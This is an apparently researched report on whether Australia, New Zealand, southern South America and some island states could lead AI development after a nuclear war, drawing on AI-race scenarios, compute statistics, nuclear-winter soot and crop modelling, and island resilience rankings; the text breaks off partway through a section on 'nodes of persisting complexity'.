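# Could Southern Hemisphere and Island States Lead AI Development After a Nuclear War?

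## What is being asked, and what would count as leading?

Many climate scientists expect a nuclear war to cause nuclear winter, which is years of reduced sunlight, cold and drought, if soot from burning cities reaches the stratosphere. Researchers who study survival after such a war often focus on Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, because most of the likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere and large oceans keep southern lands milder. Researchers who measure progress in artificial intelligence focus mostly on the United States and China. Whether the southern countries could lead AI development after a war that wrecked those two is a question that spans both fields, and almost nobody has worked on it directly.

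*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026) describes a scenario that raises this question. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who study how to do the most good. In the scenario, the world is close to artificial superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), and the country that is behind becomes afraid and starts a war. The war escalates until a large share of all nuclear weapons have exploded over cities. A severe nuclear winter sets in, and fewer than a billion people remain alive soon afterwards.

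OscarD's own concern is with values. Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill had suggested that a catastrophe of this kind might destroy democracies in particular. OscarD thinks democracies would instead "probably disproportionately survive well". The United States and Europe would be major targets, but China and Russia would fare about as badly, and the regions likely to suffer least (Australia and New Zealand, southern South America, possibly South Africa) are unusually democratic. These regions have long coasts, which bring fish and milder temperatures, grow a lot of food for their populations, and lie far from where the warheads would probably fall. The argument is plausible, though OscarD says the list of regions comes partly from querying language models.

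Even if the list is right, a democracy can survive intact and have little influence. OscarD makes a similar point about recovery, arguing that the number of democracies left matters less than whether the societies that reindustrialise are democratic. In a reply beneath OscarD's post, Denkenberger writes that worse values might last only for a while after the war, yet still shape the values of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), which could then lock them in. On that view, it matters a great deal who builds powerful AI after the war.

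### Why the AI leaders are also likely targets

The scenario needs a reason for the lagging country to attack. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) draws one from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states fight when a bargain would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state far ahead in AI might soon be able to overpower everyone else, and it cannot credibly promise that it won't. The state behind can see this coming and may decide to fight while it still can. Fast technical change also makes war more likely because each side has more secrets, so each finds it harder to judge the other's strength.

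In another scenario, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then agree to monitoring, mostly of the American side. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a leading power that attacks before a rival can overtake it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a situation short of war, in which states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. OscarD notes that aggressive sabotage could raise the risk of escalation.

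There are good reasons to doubt that an AI race would end in a nuclear exchange. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that both leading AI states have nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to picture either going to war over a rival's activity that looks harmless from outside. But the paper adds that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

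The question is worth asking because AI has become so concentrated. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A war between the United States and China would therefore involve the two leading AI developers, which together hold roughly four-fifths of the hardware. The Southern Hemisphere, by contrast, has no nuclear-armed states, as Jehn (2026) notes in *No Place to Hide* when summarising a review of which places best withstand global catastrophes.

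If the United States and China dropped out of the ranking, another country would come first. How much that would matter depends on what that country could do in AI.

### Four meanings of leading

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. Training produces or updates the weights by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the weights until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Compute is the processing capacity that both use. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Analysts express mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

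What follows depends most on the difference in hardware needed to train a model and to run one. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes a huge number of chips for weeks or months. Anyone who has the model's weights can run a copy on a tiny fraction of that hardware.

The least demanding way to lead is to run the best models that still work. A state needs weights, chips and electricity for this, but it does not need to have trained the models itself. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and copies of these open-weight models would presumably survive in many countries. The developers of the strongest American models keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. In the 2025 scenario in which China threatens war, no other country manages to steal the American system. If that were also true when a nuclear war began, the world's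 most valuable model might exist only on a few companies' servers. An Australian firm that had used it every day could not run it unless a data centre in Australia held a copy. A refuge state may also have chips on its soil that belong to, and work for, somebody else. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many systems serve customers remotely.

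Adapting a model requires more, because engineers must continue training the existing weights on a smaller body of new material, for instance on growing crops in a short, dim season or repairing machines without imported spare parts. This takes far less compute than the original training, but it requires people who know how to do it. The adapted model will usually be no more capable overall than the original, though it may be much more useful to the country that has it.

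Leading in AI today generally means training a model that beats everything before it. A refuge state would have to beat the pre-war frontier. The war might stop that frontier from advancing, but it is already high. *Superintelligence Strategy* charts decades of exponential growth in the compute that goes into AI models, and the writer Dror Poleg, working from Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of the estimated compute behind frontier models. But Stanford HAI describes a much smaller model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (individual weights) than xAI's Grok 4 and gets comparable results on several benchmarks thanks to careful selection of its training data. Matching one large model on several tests is well short of passing the frontier, so the example shows that a good model can be built with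 fewer resources, but not whether a small state could build the best one.

Making the chips would be the hardest way to lead. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), drawing on the OECD, reports that chip production can involve more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Many firms in many countries share the work. Japanese companies such as Shin-Etsu and SUMCO supply silicon wafers, others supply the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits, and a handful of gas producers supply the high-purity gases. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. A country could lead in each of the easier senses without this industry, but only while its existing chips kept working.

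### Three wars

The answer also depends on how much soot the war sends into the atmosphere and on whose cities and factories the warheads hit. Climate researchers focus on the soot, but for AI the targets matter at least as much.

A regional war is the mildest case. The standard example is an exchange between India and Pakistan, for which modellers have assumed about 5 million tonnes of soot (5 teragrams, or Tg). Such a war would be a human catastrophe and would have some effect on harvests worldwide. But American and Chinese data centres and TSMC's factories would still stand, so the order of AI powers probably wouldn't change much.

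A limited exchange between great powers might involve strikes on military bases, Taiwan or data centres, and end before either side attacked the other's cities. The amount of soot could be almost anywhere between the regional case and the worst one. The trade shock would probably be severe even if the climate effect were small. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would lead to sanctions that stopped most of the world's AI chip production, whether or not it started a wider war. Both great powers would then be damaged and short of new chips, though most of their existing computers might still be intact.

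OscarD's scenario is a full exchange between the United States and either Russia or China, in which cities burn on both sides. Modellers often use a figure of 150 Tg of soot for an all-out war between NATO and Russia, but some analysts think this is much too high, and one estimate for a US-Russia war is around 30 Tg. A war between the United States and China alone would involve far fewer warheads, since China's arsenal is much smaller than Russia's. So a war that uses a large share of the world's weapons has to involve Russia, even if it began as a dispute over AI between the United States and China. A full exchange could destroy much of the American and Chinese AI industry while causing only a moderate nuclear winter, which is about the most favourable combination for a southern state that hopes to lead AI development.

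The date of the war matters too. If it came late in the AI race, existing models would be far stronger than today's, so running or adapting them would be worth more. Cotton-Barratt expects a nuclear war to set the world economy back a long way without erasing most technological progress, and to leave the surviving powers more frightened and hostile, with stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI. MacAskill has raised the hope that survivors might instead become wary of reckless technology. OscarD agrees that this is possible but thinks the effect would be small and could go the other way.

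### Which countries are in question

The main candidates are Australia, New Zealand, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, which this report calls the less-affected states. Australia and New Zealand appear in almost every study of refuges, including the one that the risk researchers Boyd and Wilson summarised in 2022. That study compared only island nations, so its ranking leaves out South America and is no evidence of how countries there would do. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay fit OscarD's description of the far south. Much of Brazil is in the tropics, and Boyd and Wilson note that harvests there may fall less than in the north.

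It is unclear whether Iceland should count as a refuge. It is in the far north, where OscarD expects the soot to be worse, but in Boyd and Wilson's analysis it is one of only five island nations that could still feed themselves after the largest war. The answer depends on how far one trusts that result for a small, cold island that relies on trade, so it is best to treat Iceland's status as disputed.

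This report also considers Japan and Indonesia, more briefly. Jehn reports that Australia, New Zealand and Japan are the only countries with evidence of resilience against all three classes of catastrophe reviewed (loss of sunlight, loss of infrastructure, and pandemics). Japan also has chip-materials firms that no southern state can match. But it is an American ally close to China, and Epoch AI found that by May 2025 it played only a marginal role in large AI clusters. Indonesia has far more people than Australia and the largest share of world manufacturing exports among the eight islands that Boyd and Wilson profile. It falls below their food threshold in the worst case but not in the milder ones.

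### Why the answer has to come from several literatures

No published study appears to rank states by the AI capacity they would keep after a nuclear war, though several address related questions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat war as one of several events that might delay transformative AI and put the chance of avoiding such a delay at 70%, but they do not discuss who would continue AI development afterwards. The papers on AI rivalry explain how a war might start and mostly do not consider what would follow. Boyd and Wilson score islands on 13 factors, and the closest to AI are the share of people who use the internet, manufacturing exports and secondary schooling. Jehn's summary of a review covering 152 documents mentions chip factories once, as an example of a plant that cannot switch to making vaccines.

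Jehn also declines to give an overall ranking of resilience, because that would require deciding whether, for example, low inequality matters more than a domestic supply of fertiliser, which is partly a question of values. A ranking by AI capacity would avoid some of that difficulty, because whether a country could run a given model is a factual question. However, no data have been collected for such a ranking.

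Combining these literatures is risky because each holds fixed what the others let vary. Epoch AI counts chips in a world with working shipping and a supply of spare parts. Boyd and Wilson's finding that some islands could feed themselves assumes that farms still get fuel and that governments share food fairly. In crop models, Australia could grow enough food after a 150 Tg war, but it is an inference that it could therefore keep a large data centre running, and that inference fails if the diesel runs out first.

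## How badly would the climate and harvests of the Southern Hemisphere suffer?

Whether Australia could still feed itself after the largest war depends on what happens to the smoke from northern cities set on fire by warheads. The fires turn a small part of what burns into soot. Rain washes low-lying smoke out of the air within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 km up, is above the rain and can stay for years. Winds carry it into both hemispheres, where it blocks some sunlight and causes the cold and drought of a nuclear winter.

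Scientists understand fairly well how soot in the stratosphere leads to colder weather. They disagree most about the earlier steps, which determine whether the soot amounts to 150 Tg or almost nothing.

### From a burning city to a mass of soot

Most of the climate models behind nuclear-winter forecasts do not simulate fires. Researchers give them a mass of soot, which they estimate by multiplying five quantities:

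soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of the soot that rain does not remove

One example is a regional war in which 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each hit cities. The Hiroshima bomb was about that size and burned roughly 13 square kilometres, so 100 of them would burn about 1,300 square kilometres. One fuel load used in the literature is 160 kg per square metre, and if all of it burned, the fires would consume about 208 million tonnes of material. If 3% of that became soot and rain removed a fifth of the soot, about 5 million tonnes (5 Tg) would remain, which is the standard figure for such a war. With a soot yield of 2%, it would be 3.3 million tonnes.

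An error in any factor changes the result in proportion. Modellers differ most on the fuel load, and some use 1 gram per square centimetre instead of 16. That alone cuts the 5 Tg estimate to about 0.3 Tg. The true drop would be larger because the factors are linked. A fire with little fuel gives off less heat, so its smoke does not rise as high and rain removes more of it.

Studies of a full war between the United States and Russia usually assume that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit urban targets. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) starts from an earlier estimate that such a war would send 180 Tg of black carbon (the light-absorbing part of soot) into the upper air. It rounds this down to 150 Tg to allow for rain removing more of the black carbon.

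Soot grows more slowly than the number of warheads. In one widely used set of scenarios, 250 warheads of 100 kilotons on Indian and Pakistani cities produce 37 Tg of soot, or about 0.15 Tg each, while the 4,400 warheads of the larger war produce only 0.034 Tg each. This is probably because South Asian cities are very dense and because the later warheads in a big war fall on places with less to burn.

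### What happens to 150 Tg

Coupe and colleagues simulated 150 Tg of soot injected roughly 9 to 13 km above the United States and Russia over one week starting on 15 May. Sunlight heats the black particles, which heat the air around them, and the rising warm air carries some of the soot as high as 80 km. The soot covers most of the Northern Hemisphere after a week and starts to drift into the Southern Hemisphere after two.

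This lifting happened on a small scale in August 2017, when the sun heated smoke from forest fires in British Columbia and raised it from about 12 km to above 20 km within a few weeks. The smoke weighed a few tenths of a teragram, and only a few per cent of it was black carbon. The event therefore supports the mechanism but does not show that city fires would send up hundreds of times as much.

The particles slowly stick together, grow heavier and sink. In the 2019 model, the mass of soot in the air falls to about a third every three and a half years, and less than 2 Tg remains after a decade. An older model that Coupe and colleagues used for comparison kept the particles at a fixed size, so they fell more slowly and 19 Tg was still in the air after ten years. The two models still agree closely on the first few years, which matter most for survival.

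During the first six months, only 30 to 40% of normal sunlight reaches the ground, averaged over the world. Sunlight stays below 40% for three years and takes about ten years to recover, which would reduce solar power as well as crop yields. A year after the war, the world is about 9.5°C colder than normal. The cold is deepest about two years after the war because the oceans lose heat slowly.

The northern continents cool the most. Inland North America and Eurasia are 20°C or more below normal for up to three summers. In Iowa the nightly low rises above freezing only once in two years. Every part of Russia has fewer than 25 consecutive frost-free days in the season examined, and much of the interior United States has fewer than 50, which is too few to grow grain.

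### Why the south would cool less

The soot starts over the northern continents and is thickest there in the early weeks. High-altitude winds then even it out, and over the following years the Southern Hemisphere has only slightly less than the north.

The ocean makes a bigger difference, because water stores far more heat than soil or rock, and it mixes, so heat from below can warm the surface as it cools. Most of the Southern Hemisphere is water, and no southern farming region lies as deep inside a large continent as Iowa or southern Siberia. Australia and South America would lose much of their sunlight too, but the surrounding sea would release heat for years and winds would carry it inland. In the simulation, the Southern Ocean cools less than most oceans because the winds around Antarctica tighten and shift towards the pole, which reduces the mixing of surface and deep water.

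Southern farmland is also warmer to begin with. In much of Australia's wheat belt, heat damages crops more often than cold does, so cooling of a few degrees would do less harm there than in Saskatchewan, and might even help.

Exact figures for individual Southern Hemisphere countries are scarce. Coupe and colleagues map the temperature changes but give no averages for Australia, New Zealand or South America. Their text supports a ranking, with continental interiors cooling most and oceans least, more firmly than any specific figure for Canberra or Montevideo.

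The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, provides a rough check on the models. It put enough sulphur into the stratosphere to cause the "year without a summer" in parts of Europe and North America. Wilson, Valler and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Tambora Volcanic Eruption of 1815 on Islands*, reviewed historical evidence for 31 large islands and compared reconstructed temperatures there with those at inland sites on the same latitudes. Nearly all the islands cooled, but less than the continents did, and southern islands cooled least. Tambora is close to the equator and its haze spread over both hemispheres, so haze staying in the north cannot explain why the southern islands cooled less. The eruption is therefore a fair test of the ocean's influence, but it is a poor guide to how severe the cooling would be after a nuclear war, because Tambora's cooling was a small fraction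 of what the models give for 150 Tg of soot.

### Rain

Rainfall is harder to predict than temperature. Coupe and colleagues found that global rainfall drops by about 30% within months of the war and by as much as 58% three years later. Cooler seas evaporate less water, and weaker sunlight reduces the rising air that produces rain. The Asian summer monsoon fails for at least seven years.

The pattern in the south is mixed. Because the north cools more, the belt of heavy tropical rain moves south from its usual average position, 3 or 4 degrees north of the equator, to as far as 2.5 degrees south. Other simulations show the same movement with only 5 Tg of soot. In the 150 Tg run, dry regions of Australia, South America and South Africa get more rain than normal from June to August, though they normally get little in those months.

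Other results are less encouraging. Truthdig's *Nuclear War Would Set Off Climate Catastrophe*, a press account of modelling for what appears to be a regional war, reports that western Australia could become 20 to 60% drier and that South America and southern Africa would get less rain. Western Australia grows much of the country's wheat. The 150 Tg simulation also produces a long-lasting pattern like El Niño, the warming of the eastern Pacific that today tends to bring drought to eastern Australia and wet weather to Uruguay and north-eastern Argentina. Nobody knows whether those links would hold in such a different climate.

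Less rain does not always leave plants with less water, because soil dries more slowly in cold, dim weather. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that cooling might increase plant growth in many regions now short of water, but would reduce it in cold, high-latitude regions. Much of inland Australia is short of water and so might benefit. But the finding is about ecosystems in general and may not hold for wheat, which needs rain at particular times.

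### From weather to food

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University, which included several of the same climate modellers, estimated how this weather would affect the world's food supply. Their study is the main source for the claim that Australia and New Zealand would still have enough to eat, and that claim depends heavily on the study's methods.

The study, *Global food insecurity and famine*, modelled six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes (Tg). For each amount, it fed simulated temperature, rainfall and sunlight into a crop model for maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and simulated ocean conditions into a model of commercial fishing. It assumed that a country's output of every other crop would change by the average change in its four modelled crops. It estimated livestock production from the grass and grain available as feed.

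In all six cases, the war lasts one week in May and the world eats its stored food during that year. The published results describe the following year, which the team calls Year 2. International food trade stops completely. The team considered this likely because countries facing shortages would ban exports, and harvests would fall especially far in big exporters such as the United States and Russia.

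They then tested different responses by farmers and governments. In the case closest to normal life, people keep their livestock and feed them the same share of the harvest. In a partial adjustment, half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people and the other half still feeds animals. In the most drastic case, farmers give up livestock after the first year and fishing fleets work much harder. The partial adjustment saves the most people, because in the drastic case only half of the animal feed goes to people and the rest produces no food.

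| Soot (Tg) | Warheads and yield | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of Year 2 | Food calories, United States | Food calories, China | Food calories, Russia | Food calories, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 × 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million | +71% | −2% | +25% | +14% |
| 16 | 250 × 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million | −1% | −41% | −56% | −6% |
| 27 | 250 × 50 kt | 97 million | 1.43 billion | −33% | −60% | −81% | −17% |
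| 37 | 250 × 100 kt | 127 million | 2.08 billion | −60% | −75% | −88% | −28% |
| 47 | 500 × 100 kt | 164 million | 2.51 billion | −79% | −82% | −89% | −37% |
| 150 | 4,400 × 100 kt | 360 million | 5.34 billion | −99% | −100% | −99% | −77% |

All the figures in the table come from the partial-adjustment case, and the calorie columns show the change from 2010. The scenarios from 5 to 47 Tg are wars between India and Pakistan, while the 150 Tg war involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe. The calorie figures include only the effects of the weather and the end of trade, not the bombing of farms, roads and ports, so the American and Russian figures for the largest war are, if anything, too optimistic.

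For the column of people without food, the team assumed that each country would give as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough for regular activity at a low body weight, and give everyone else nothing. It then counted those who got nothing, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion. If governments shared food equally, the death toll would be different, and possibly higher in the worst cases, since everyone might then get too little to survive.

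Averaged over the first five years after the war, world crop calories fall by 7% with 5 Tg of soot, more than in any year since international records began in 1961. With 47 Tg they fall by up to half, and with 150 Tg they are down by about 90% three to four years after the war. Fishing cannot fill the gap, because wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories and decline as plankton get less light.

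With 150 Tg of soot, the average food supply per person worldwide would fall from about 2,855 kilocalories a day in 2010 to around 650. In most countries the average person would get less than the body burns at rest. The team finds that Australia would be an exception, with more food per person than other nations, and that New Zealand would also suffer less than most. It says both would probably receive many refugees from Asia and elsewhere, but its calculations don't include them.

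### Exports as a buffer

Part of the southern advantage comes from food surpluses and has little to do with climate. To model the end of trade, the team multiplied each country's food supply by the ratio of its production to its domestic use. A country that grows three times as much food as it uses starts with three times its normal supply, so it could lose two-thirds of its harvest and still eat as before.

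Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and Uruguay are large food exporters with small populations. Brazil also exports a lot of food, although it has over 200 million people. The buffer therefore probably applies to most of the less-affected states, but this is an inference from how the calculation works. It is less certain for South America than for Australia because South America's main export crops, soybeans and maize, prefer warmth and are grown largely for animal feed. How well people in Brazil and Argentina ate would depend on how quickly they started eating the crops they now feed to livestock.

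At 16 Tg, for example, the US food supply would fall by 46% if Americans went on feeding their animals as usual, but by less than 1% if they ate half of the feed grain themselves.

### Australia's case rests on wheat

In the simulation, Australians get almost half of their calories from wheat once trade stops. Wheat affects the country's results even more than that share suggests. The team calculated each country's crop losses as a calorie-weighted average of its four modelled crops, and Australia grows less than 1% as much rice, maize or soybeans as wheat, so its average is practically its wheat result. The team then applied that average to barley, canola, sugar, fruit, vegetables and animal feed crops. Only pasture and sea fish were estimated separately.

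In the model, Australian spring wheat yields more after a nuclear war, or only slightly less, because the cooler weather suits it. An error in that result would make the model wrong about nearly everything Australians would eat.

That may be right. Inland Australia is hot and dry, and cooler air would slow the loss of water from the soil. Australian farmers sow wheat in autumn and it grows through the mild winter, so it already copes with cool weather. Farmers could also switch to hardier varieties and plant wheat on land that is now too hot for it. The team's calculation doesn't account for either change.

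But the model leaves out killing frosts, the loss of pollinators and ultraviolet damage, all of which could reduce harvests further. A frost at flowering can ruin a wheat crop that has survived the rest of the winter, and many fruits need pollinators, though wheat does not. The model also assumes that farmers have their usual fuel and fertiliser. The team notes that most crop models were built for today's climate or a warmer one, so nobody has tested how they handle sudden cold. In a comparison at 5 Tg of soot, this crop model showed smaller losses than the average of six others, which suggests that it tends to underestimate the damage. For each soot level above 5 Tg, the team had only one run of one climate model and one crop model.

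The finding that Australia loses less than other large countries seems sound to me, both on physical grounds and because of its exports. The claim that it would lose almost nothing after 150 Tg is much less well supported.

### New Zealand's missing crops

A different group has studied how New Zealand would feed itself, which allows a separate check. Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical Optimization of Frost Resistant Crop Production*, found that wheat and carrots were the combination of frost-resistant crops that could feed the whole country on the least land. At present levels of production, frost-resistant crops would fall 26% short of the country's needs after a war that caused no nuclear winter, and 71% short after a 150 Tg war, assuming that yields fall by 61%.

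The two shortfalls are consistent, because current output covers 74% of needs and a 61% fall in yields would reduce that to about 29%. So New Zealand has the climate and land to feed itself on hardy crops but does not currently grow enough of them.

New Zealanders would not necessarily starve, because most of the country's farmland is pasture, which withstands frost, and its dairy and meat industries normally export most of what they produce. The two results differ mainly because one includes milk and meat and the other doesn't. Together they suggest that New Zealand's food would be secure only if its herds, dairy factories and refrigerated transport kept working, or if farmers could plant much more wheat within a season or two. That would take seed, fuel and planning, and Wilson, Payne and Boyd want the government to start planning before any war.

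### Ozone and ultraviolet light

Ultraviolet light would also threaten southern countries. In the simulation by Coupe and colleagues, soot heats the stratosphere by more than 100°C for about three years. Heating on that scale destroys ozone, which normally shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Thick soot blocks much of this light too, so the danger grows as the soot clears, before the ozone has recovered.

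The extent of ozone loss is uncertain. Most models assume that the smoke is pure black carbon, which may exaggerate the loss high up, but real smoke also contains organic compounds that could destroy more ozone lower down. Research cited in *Nuclear war nuclear winter and the food system* suggests that ultraviolet light would seriously damage crops only in the most severe scenarios. For the less-affected states, the risk of such damage is another reason to doubt the most optimistic forecasts for a 150 Tg war, but it is a minor concern in milder wars.

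### How much soot would there really be?

Everything so far is based on an assumed amount of soot. The longest-running dispute in this field is whether the soot would rise high enough to affect the climate much.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the standard regional war scenario, with 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each. Unlike most climate modellers, they also simulated the fires. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the usual estimate, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain removed it, so they found no nuclear winter. When they placed 5 Tg of soot directly in the upper air, as others had done, their climate model cooled by about as much as other models had.

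So the two sides largely agree on what soot in the stratosphere does. They disagree about how it gets there.

Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen, who have worked on the nuclear-winter models, replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a sparsely built American suburb instead of a crowded South Asian city, and had stopped the simulated fire after less than an hour. The firestorms in Hamburg and Hiroshima, in which many fires merged and drew in air from all sides, burned for hours. Reisner and colleagues answered that Indian and Pakistani cities consist largely of concrete, which would not burn as wooden Hiroshima did. They also ran a case with over 70 times as much fuel, which produced a firestorm with air rising at nearly 180 metres per second. By one calculation from their figures, only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere even in that case.

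That figure is hard to reconcile with the 80% of smoke that other researchers assume would survive the rain. Some critics take it as a sign that the Los Alamos model cannot simulate a real firestorm. I don't think outsiders can settle this, since no one has measured the smoke from a burning modern city of millions.

Results from a group at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, suggest that the outcome depends mainly on how much fuel there is to burn. With 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the smoke stayed low, rain removed it and the global climate did not change. With 16 grams and fires like those of the Second World War, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the world for about four years, a shorter time than earlier studies had found.

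The National Academies committee, which did no modelling of its own, traced the steps from warheads to famine. It similarly concluded that scientists understand the climate's behaviour relatively well, but understand fires, emissions and human reactions much less. The gaps it listed in the early steps include how much burnable material modern cities contain, whether rubble burns like a standing building, and how much of the smoke rain would remove. Old city fires may be poor guides because construction materials and fire standards have changed. The committee also warned that two reasonable sets of assumptions about the smoke can give vastly different outcomes for the same war.

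The committee also questioned the size of the war. Some older studies assumed that countries would fire all their weapons, but the committee thought about half was more plausible, since each side would hold some back. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, compared with the 4,400 behind the 150 Tg figure, and the committee expects military planners to aim more at non-urban targets than at cities. Both changes mean less soot, but the committee did not convert its scenarios into teragrams. We can't simply scale 150 Tg by 2,000/4,400 to get 68 Tg, because the densest cities produce the most soot per warhead and a smaller war might still hit all of them.

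The Los Alamos results weaken the case for nuclear winter after a regional war more than after a full one. The simulations used 15-kiloton bombs. A 100-kiloton warhead ignites a much larger area, which should make it easier for fires to merge and lift their smoke. If thousands of warheads were used, even a small share of the smoke could put several teragrams (Tg) into the stratosphere. I suspect a full exchange would produce well under 150 Tg, and an estimate near 30 Tg is easier to defend, but the evidence doesn't rule out either extreme.

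### What less soot would do to the southern advantage

Less soot would be good for people in Australia or Chile, but it would not necessarily improve their countries' chances of leading AI development afterwards, because leading depends on how well a country fares relative to others.

With 5 Tg of soot, the south's climate would give it almost no advantage. The United States and Russia could feed their people more than adequately by eating some of the grain they now feed to animals, and China would lose only about 2% of its food calories. If a full exchange produced this little soot, because city fires sent little of their smoke high into the atmosphere, the southern states' advantage would come from not being hit. Their ports, power stations and universities would still be standing. The northern powers would have lost many of theirs, but their survivors could still farm.

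Between roughly 16 and 47 Tg of soot, the climate would damage harvests more in the north than in the south, adding substantially to the south's advantage of not having been bombed. This gap would open sooner for some northern countries than for others. At 16 Tg, Russia would lose more than half of its food, while the United States would lose almost none if its people ate the grain normally fed to livestock. At 37 Tg, the American loss would be 60%, and with railways and refineries also damaged, hunger would be widespread even if the government shared food well. Southern countries would still have harvests to live on and could eat the food they normally export.

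By the Rutgers team's figures, the gap between northern and southern harvests is widest at 150 Tg, when the northern powers would have practically no harvests for years. But the National Academies committee expects regional differences in ecosystem sensitivity to shrink as the number of detonations rises, because a severe enough shock overwhelms local differences. If that applied to farms too, the south would still do better than the north after the worst war, but it would have much less to spare, and a country struggling to feed itself has little labour, fuel or electricity left for computing.

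## Which states would still have a working industrial society?

Besides food, an industrial society would need fuel, medicines, spare parts and a government that people will obey when these run short after a nuclear war. Several studies have ranked countries with these needs in mind, and most put Australia and New Zealand at or near the top. The studies draw on one another and rely on peacetime statistics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A fuel shortage in 2026 showed how much both countries depend on imports.

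### Scoring the islands

Boyd and Wilson looked for island nations that could survive a nuclear winter with their industry and institutions more or less intact. They started with 38 islands for which the Rutgers team had modelled harvests, and reduced each island's estimated food energy production per person by the percentage the model predicts for a 150 Tg war. Five would still produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Mauritius, Indonesia and the Philippines would reach that level only in milder wars, but Boyd and Wilson kept them in the comparison.

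They then listed 13 factors that might help a society hold together: food, energy, communications, infrastructure, access to trading partners, manufacturing, social cohesion, social capital, political stability, defence, education, health security and population. For nearly all of them they used an existing statistic, such as internet use for communications and military spending for defence. They ranked the eight islands on each factor and averaged the ranks.

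| Island nation | Energy produced, as a share of energy used | Infrastructure quality (0–7) | Manufacturing exports (China = 1) | Political stability | Average rank, all factors | Average rank, three industrial factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 320% | 4.70 | 0.042 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| New Zealand | 76% | 4.76 | 0.0079 | 1.49 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Iceland | 88% | 5.60 | 0.00057 | 1.39 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
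| Indonesia | 184% | 4.13 | 0.052 | −0.50 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Mauritius | 16% | 4.49 | 0.0007 | 0.89 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Philippines | 49% | 2.96 | 0.025 | −0.79 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

These figures come from Boyd and Wilson's summary of their preprint. The journal version changed some of the numbers but not the main conclusions. The last column, which is not theirs, ranks the six islands shown on energy, infrastructure and manufacturing alone.

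In the model, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu would lose little of their food, but they have very little manufacturing or modern infrastructure, so they would not have an industrial economy. Many of their people might carry on much as before, since farmers who use few imported inputs would lose less when imports stopped.

A plain average of the 13 factors gives internet use as much weight as energy. Six of the factors (internet use, cohesion, social capital, political stability, education and health security) tend to be high in any rich, well-governed country, and only three describe its industry. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between countries. Australia's manufacturing score is more than five times New Zealand's, but Australia ranks only two places higher among these six islands. Iceland ranks third overall, even though it has a smaller share of world manufacturing exports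 than Mauritius.

Australia stays first even if only the three industrial factors count. New Zealand's second place probably depends on the weighting, because on those three factors alone Indonesia rises to second and New Zealand drops level with Iceland.

The statistics were also measured while these countries could trade. Australia produces 320% of the energy it uses because it exports a lot of coal and gas. But its tractors and trucks run on diesel, and it imports about 90% of its refined fuel, according to IBTimes Australia's *Australia Fuel Crisis Deepens as Diesel Prices Soar and Reserves Dwindle* (2026). New Zealand scores well on internet use, but Boyd and Wilson note that it has only four undersea fibre connections and depends on two international cloud providers. Some of its major banks keep important data abroad.

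### Places that keep their complexity

King and Jones (2021), in *Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of ‘Nodes of Persisting Complexity’*, imagine a general collapse, not mainly one caused by nuclear war. In this "de-complexification", as they call it, energy use, economic activity and the links between countries all shrink. A node of persisting complexity is a place that would keep more of these than other places because its starting conditions were favourable.

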